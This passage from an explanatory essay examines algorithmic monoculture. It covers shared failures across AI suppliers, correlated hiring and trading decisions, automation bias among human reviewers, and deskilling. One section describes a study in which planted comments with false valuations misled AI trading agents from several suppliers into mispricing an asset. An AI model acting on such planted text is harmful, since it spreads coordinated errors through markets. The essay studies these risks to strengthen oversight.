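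On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing differed most. Similarity in what the answers meant made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. The link with writing patterns is modest, but it suggests that a firm could choose a second supplier by testing that supplier's model against the first supplier's instead of relying on the company's name.

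### Questions that every model gets wrong

Using many suppliers does not rule out a shared failure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. The models all failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model that matched the measured correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such cases, the true rate is uncertain, but its 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% lies entirely above the prediction.

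Pairwise correlations cannot reveal the risk that all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, if the third always fails when the other two do, or on none, if the third is always right when the other two fail.

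Chen explains the excess with a simple model in which all AI models fail together on a small share of questions and independently on the rest. In the table's example, all of them fail on the same 5% of questions and each gets 10% of the others wrong, so each model gets 14.5% wrong overall.

| Number of models | All wrong, with a shared 5% | All wrong, if errors were fully independent |
|---|---|---|
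| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | almost never |

Adding a second supplier removes more than half of the failures in this example, but adding a third removes hardly any. The failure rate never falls below 5%, however many suppliers the firm uses.

How often every model fails at once depends on the type of task. All 18 models that Chen tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five. On multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same ten wrong, according to a panel of five AI judges. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess the right answer. Firms mostly give AI open-ended work, such as drafting a contract or assessing a claim,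 so the higher rates of shared failure are probably the better guide.

Using several suppliers' models on every task and taking the majority answer is also an unreliable remedy. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the trio, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were of similar quality, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points on average.

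Missing data may cause some of these common failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models that learn from one dataset. Training another model on the same data can help with errors that come from chance in the training process, but not with errors that come from gaps in the data. For example, if a legitimate type of insurance claim makes up one in 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 cases contains none, and every model that learns from such a sample may reject claims of that type. A sample of 5,000 cases reduces the chance to 0.7%. AI suppliers have separate datasets that overlap, so their models share this problem only to the extent that the same cases are missing from all the datasets.

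These error rates don't measure the probability that a whole market fails in a given quarter. If every insurer's model misjudges 5% of claims, the losses are much the same each quarter, and each insurer can allow for them in its prices. The losses become a shared shock when the difficult cases arrive together or the losses surface together. A court might rule that several insurers' models had wrongly rejected the same type of claim for three years, and all of those insurers would owe compensation at once. An insurer with a different supplier would escape only if its model had assessed those claims differently.

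### When every firm uses the better algorithm

Shared algorithms can do harm without any sudden failure, as in the earlier hiring result. That result comes from a model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), in which firms take turns, in random order, hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for every buyer.

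A small example shows how the better ranking can lead to worse hires. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A firm's own assessment puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. For the vendor's algorithm, the figures are 55%, 25% and 20%.

| This firm uses | Its rival uses | Chance that this firm hires the good candidate |
|---|---|---|
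| Own assessment | Own assessment | 40.6% |
| Algorithm | Own assessment | 44.4% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 40.0% |
| Own assessment | Algorithm | 39.1% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each ends up slightly worse off than if neither did. When the algorithm mistakenly ranks a weaker candidate first, the firm that chooses second relies on the same flawed ranking. If the firms had assessed candidates independently, the second firm would have had another chance to spot the better one.

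Selection does not correct this. When only one firm uses the algorithm, it hires the good candidate 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for its rival, so the rival loses ground by using its own method. When both use the algorithm, they are equally worse off, so neither gains on the other.

If the algorithm's advantage is smaller, a firm may prefer not to use it when its rival does, but the firm still does not get ahead of the rival. Suppose the algorithm ranks the good candidate first 52% of the time and third 23% of the time. If both firms use it, each has a 38.5% chance of hiring that candidate. If one firm goes back to its own assessment, its chance rises to 40.0%, but its rival's rises to 42.1% because the rival no longer competes with a firm using an identical list.

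### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when employers share a vendor. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all assessed by algorithms built by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. An algorithm then recommended or rejected them for each position, rejecting about 42% of applications on average.

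Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from the actual rates, and the share of people rejected everywhere was above it for every number of applications.

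They also looked at an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms that did not all use one vendor. The number of applicants with no success anywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including job level and country, so the vendor may not explain the whole contrast.

Most of the employers used different algorithms, because Pymetrics trained a model for each client on the game results of at least 50 of the client's own employees. But applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so the same scores for a person went into many models. A firm that asks for its own version of a vendor's product may therefore still make much the same decisions as the vendor's other clients.

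The study did not measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it shows that the decisions were alike but not whether they were wrong. The decisions were also far from identical. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant.

### A common signal in a financial market

Models from different suppliers can also fail together because they read the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. These remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference, although with only 21 pairs of models the study could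 have missed a moderate effect.

If *N* models have remainders with variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first part disappears as more models join, but the second does not. The second part is the correlation multiplied by the variance, the same product that counts against a type of firm in the equation for market share. In the experiment, about half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many models traded.

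Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which AI agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, their similarity was useful, and prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the number of agents increased. In a second version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. Pricing errors in markets with only AI agents were then five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders.

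The researchers tested two Anthropic models and one from Google, each in its own market, and the comments misled all three. With neutral comments, every order pushed the price towards the true value, but with misleading ones only 42% to 68% did. A trading firm that had switched between these suppliers would still have followed the false signal. None of the three was a leading model by late 2026, and a stronger one might be more sceptical. However, the correlation results give no reason to expect stronger models to differ more from one another.

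### How much of the worry is sound?

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics of monoculture rely too much on the comparison with farming. If disease destroys the only crop that farmers have planted, nobody gets the harvest, but if an algorithm ranks one applicant below another, the other applicant gets the job. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, since someone who narrowly misses the first job may be at the top of the list for the second.

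They take another objection more seriously: that a variety of algorithms uses more information than a single one. But they add that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one and sell it to everyone. The combined algorithm could decide at least as well as the separate ones, and often better, though they are unsure whether combining them is practical.

These arguments are about the quality and fairness of decisions, and they apply less well to interruptions. When a model that every insurer uses goes offline, claims go unpaid at all of them, and no one else receives the money in the way that another applicant gets a job. A combined algorithm would reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes, but if every insurer bought it from the same vendor, a fault at that vendor would still stop them all.

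Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how monoculture is measured. Two models may fail together because some questions are hard. In the example with the shared 5%, both models are wrong on 5.95% of questions, compared with the 2.1% expected if their errors were independent. If an analyst classifies that 5% as very hard questions, the models' errors are otherwise independent and the apparent monoculture disappears.

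Something similar happened with the real data from Stanford that Kim and colleagues had used. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these hardly seemed correlated, because a question that all of them missed just looked hard. As the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right, they could see how similar OpenAI's models were. A finding of little monoculture could therefore mean either that the models are independent or that all the models in the comparison are alike.

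This criticism bears more on why models fail together than on how often they do. Chen's 67 models all missed the same 17 problems, whatever the reason. A firm whose two suppliers both fail on a difficult claim has no protection, even if the two errors are statistically independent. The reason matters when the firm decides what to do next. A model trained on different data may help if the failures come from a shared gap in training data, but another supplier won't help if the problem is hard for any model. Whether people would do better is a separate question.

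### What a second supplier covers

A second supplier can protect a firm if a model is withdrawn, one company has an outage, an update goes wrong or a supplier goes bankrupt. This requires that the firm has tested the fallback, that the fallback has spare capacity, and that the two suppliers don't depend on the same data centre or fall under the same government order. A second supplier also gives some protection against mistakes that only one model makes, and more if the firm has checked that the two models tend to fail on different tasks. It gives little or no protection against gaps shared by all suppliers' data, tasks that are too hard for every current model, or false information that reaches all the models.

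A firm has to be able to switch between suppliers. Relying only on a different supplier is not enough, because that supplier can fail too, as the earlier comparison of two equally unreliable models showed.

In the running example, failures occur in 5% of periods. Suppose a second supplier lowers a firm's normal growth factor from 1.10 to 1.09 and protects it completely in an interruption but not in a shared error, when the firm shrinks to 0.30 of its size like its exposed rivals. The firm then outgrows those rivals in the long run if more than about 13% of failures are interruptions. If the second supplier instead lowers the growth factor to 1.05, as caution does in the original example, interruptions must make up more than about 71% of failures.

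Nobody appears to have measured how many of the most costly AI failures are interruptions and how many are shared errors. A second supplier probably costs less than a trained staff, so it could be worthwhile even if most serious failures are shared errors. However, it would not protect the firm from any of the shared errors.

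## Does human oversight still work when the automation fails everywhere?

Staff protect a firm from a shared failure only if they can notice it, stop the system and do enough of the work by hand until the system works again. In an interruption, the system has already stopped, so only the manual work matters. In a shared error, the output looks normal, so a firm may never ask its staff to take over, even if they could do all the work by hand.

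### Noticing the failure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews experiments on both kinds of error among people who read mammograms. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures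 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

This bias can make reviewers at separate firms fail together. Suppose two very experienced radiologists at different hospitals read the same mammogram with the same suggestion, and otherwise err independently. With these figures, both misrate the mammogram about 3% of the time when the suggestion is right, but about 30% when the suggestion is wrong.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, ten British readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI.

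Both experiments contained far more AI errors than readers see in practice, so they show that the bias exists but not how often it does harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

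Experience helps people resist AI errors in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered normal from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. A short course on AI may not be enough, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who could consult error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in half the cases.

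How a firm organises the checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If an insurer's reviewer can approve a claim with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the reviewer will probably approve too many claims.

### Do people share the models' mistakes?

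Reviewers could also miss a shared error because they would have made it themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined this possibility with 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. Spiro asked for the probability of each event from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models from three companies when they came out. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

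That figure probably overstates how far the models share a bias. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question because they knew nothing about the outcomes, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though they shared no bias.

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The site's combined human forecast moved towards the models' answers, but it also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the human forecast had moved only about 2% of the distance to the models' answers, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

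This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and much more accurate than any of the three models. And Spiro took the later human forecasts from February 2023 onwards, before any of the three models came out, so many of the forecasters could have consulted only earlier models.

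A third comparison is more worrying for human oversight. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to confirm this, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions. But if the models did learn human biases, a reviewer with no automation bias could still make the same mistake as the model.

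### Stopping the system

Human oversight is of little use if nobody acts on warnings. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to stop the losses, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly.

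Knight's failure shows how quickly a firm can lose the chance to intervene. Knight had people who could have switched the system off, but no adequate procedure for when and how to do it. Because Knight failed alone, the case doesn't show what happens to market share after a shared failure.

Human reviewers can also make the mistake of stopping automation too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy West Point and members of the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers who do this protect a firm from some errors but reduce its growth in normal periods.

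Kahn and colleagues describe opposite failures in two American weapons systems. The army's procedures for its Patriot missiles favoured trusting the automation, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The navy's procedures for its Aegis system favoured human judgement. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. The crew believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

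People in a business may be more willing to stop an automated system if work can continue without it. An insurer that can still assess claims by hand can stop a suspect model and delay only some payments. Without that ability, stopping the model halts all claims processing, so managers have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

### Doing the work by hand

The number of staff limits how much work a firm can do when its automation fails. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and employs ten reviewers, who each approve 100 of the AI system's decisions a day. If each reviewer can assess 15 claims a day without the system, the insurer can handle only 15% of its claims during an outage. To handle half, it would need 34 trained assessors.

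In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and disabled computers at many large companies at once, including the shipping company Maersk. Maersk's staff took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp while the company rebuilt its network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that the rebuild had taken ten days and that volumes had fallen by only 20% because people handled the rest manually. Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million.

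The 80% figure comes from Maersk's chairman, and many of the containers were already at sea when the attack came. Maersk still had thousands of employees who knew how to move cargo, because it had automated its records but not their jobs. An insurer that had replaced most of its assessors could not improvise in the same way.

A smaller incident at a British breast-screening service also shows the advantage of having people who still do the work. In 2023 a coding error in Aberdeen kept the scans of 29.1% of women from reaching an AI system that the service was testing. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that human readers found cancer at nearly the same rate in the two groups, 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000 women. The service missed only the extra cancers that the AI might have found, because its readers still did their routine work.

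### What happens to unused skills

People who stay in their jobs may still get worse at working without AI. In the best-known measurement, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

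The AI may not have caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system was introduced, so heavier workloads might have contributed (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Even if the AI was entirely responsible, the doctors kept almost four-fifths of their earlier detection rate. Losing a fifth of its staff's skill is a much smaller problem for a firm than losing nine-tenths of its staff.

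A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

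Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it for only some patients. A firm facing a sudden failure is more like the Polish case, because its staff will have been using the AI until it stops. If skill returns after several weeks of practice, it will help in a long outage but not in the first few days, when many customers decide whether to leave.

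The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Neither study tested people who had delegated the whole task for years, which is the case that matters most for a highly automated firm.

### When a market cannot easily go back

Loss of skill can also keep a whole market dependent on AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investment managers who choose between AI and their own judgement. The AI systems' errors are partly shared, while the managers' own errors are independent. A manager who departs from the consensus and does badly may lose the job, so each manager who adopts AI puts more pressure on the others to adopt it.

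Over some range of career pressure, the market can settle at either low or high AI adoption. Once the pressure passes a critical level, the low-adoption outcome disappears and the market tips into a monoculture. Trading on the AI's predictions then moves prices, which affects the companies' real value and the data used to train the next AI. The predictions become partly self-fulfilling, so the AI looks more accurate than it is, and an error that all the systems share does more damage.

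Meanwhile, the managers' own judgement gets worse. In each period, the variance of a manager's errors is multiplied by 1 + *κd*, where *d* is the manager's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1, and *κ* is the rate at which unused skill decays. Meng and Chen set *κ* to 0.02 in their simulation, so the variance doubles in 35 periods for a manager who relies on AI completely. Going back to human judgement therefore becomes less attractive the longer the monoculture lasts.

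A simplified example shows why managers may not return to their own judgement when career pressure eases. Suppose that using their own judgement is worth 2 more a year to managers than using AI, but a fifth of them use AI regardless. A manager who doesn't use AI faces a penalty of *c* times the share of managers who do, where *c* is the strength of career pressure. At first this penalty is 0.2*c*, so the others switch to AI only when *c* rises above 10. Once everyone has switched, the penalty is *c*, and nobody goes back until *c* falls below 2. If lost skill reduces the advantage of human judgement from 2 to 0.5, *c* has to fall below 0.5. If AI has become the better choice, nobody goes back even without career pressure.

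Meng and Chen claim that without loss of skill, the market would leave the monoculture at the same level of pressure at which it entered. That seems too strong. In the example, managers switch to AI at 10 and return at 2 even if nobody's skill declines, and Meng and Chen's own model has two stable outcomes over a range of pressure. Loss of skill makes the return harder, but it isn't the only obstacle.

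Their data come from the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their shareholdings. The full set covers 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024, but the main test of convergence stops in 2022 and includes only managers with at least $500 million. Average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios). It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

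The rise is small, and portfolios can become more alike for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds. Meng and Chen use statistical controls to separate the effect of AI from these other causes, but describe the causal evidence as suggestive. They measure the spread of AI partly by counting phrases such as "machine learning" in company filings, which doesn't measure how firms make decisions. Quarterly data also can't show whether managers rushed to sell on the same day.

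The data are least informative about the loss of skill, because they cannot distinguish managers who have become worse at judging investments from managers who could still do it but sensibly spend their time on something else. The simulation does not show a complete monoculture, since adoption rose from 10% to only about 40%. It suggests that going back takes longer than tipping, more than 15 years compared with about eight.

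The model only partly fits insurers and freight brokers, because their AI systems' predictions don't move a market price. But as in the model, their managers compare themselves with rivals, and their staff can forget how to do the work. After a shared failure, such firms might want to copy a rival's human oversight but find too few trained people to hire. That shortage would slow the copying that otherwise erases a cautious firm's advantage before the next failure.

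### Oversight in name only

If a firm's reviewers cannot catch errors or take over the work, the firm pays them and still fails along with the firms that have no reviewers, so it would have done better to dismiss them.

A practised fallback makes the loss smaller. In the running example, a firm wins in the long run if its fallback preserves at least 73% of its business in every failure. If the fallback works in some failures but not in others, the firm's correlation with exposed firms falls below 1.

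Suppose a cautious firm's fallback either works perfectly or does nothing, and that the firm shrinks to about 29% of its size when the fallback does nothing. If failures occur in 5% of periods, the fallback has to work in at least about 72% of those failures for the firm to outgrow exposed firms in the long run. A firm that has never tried its fallback has little reason to believe the fallback is that reliable.

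Competition can also turn working oversight into nominal oversight without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose that keeping reviewers who merely sign off on results lowers normal growth from 1.10 to 1.09, while keeping enough trained people to take over lowers it to 1.05. If both kinds of firm start at the same size, the firms that can take over hold about 18% of the two groups' combined business after 40 periods without a failure. Both kinds could still truthfully say that a person checks every decision. Customers, investors and regulators who can't tell them apart would think some firms were just doing the same thing more cheaply.

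### What a firm would have to measure

The simplest statistic, how often reviewers overrule the AI, is hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, that the model is accurate, or that the cases are easy. A high rate may mean that reviewers are tired of false alarms.

A firm could test whether its reviewers notice failures by mixing known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The test should include cases where the AI fails to flag a problem, since readers in the mammogram study missed many of those. It should also include past cases whose outcome is now known, because the people who design the test may otherwise leave out mistakes they share with the model.

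The firm would also need to record how long someone takes to stop the system after the first warning, including at night and when senior managers are away. At Knight, a 45-minute delay was enough to threaten the firm's survival.

Measuring manual capacity requires switching the automation off. Meng and Chen propose quarterly "fire drills" for financial firms and compulsory tests of whether staff can override the AI, like the proficiency tests pilots take. A useful drill would record how much of the normal work people complete and how many mistakes they make. It would also have to switch off any AI in vendors' software.

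British breast screening already tests its readers' skill. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes sets of 60 cases that readers must assess as part of routine quality control. Experts know the correct answers, so the service can compare readers with one another and with their own past results.

Small changes are harder to detect in ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 825 examinations done without AI before the change and about 825 after it. Many firms will not have that many cases without AI, so they would need test sets or pooled results from several offices.

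Finally, the firm would have to estimate how much business it would keep at its measured capacity, since that determines its market share. An insurer that can process 40% of its claims might keep nearly all its customers through a two-day outage but lose most of them in a month-long one. A one-afternoon drill can't reveal this difference, because staff can postpone their other work and the difficult claims for a few hours.
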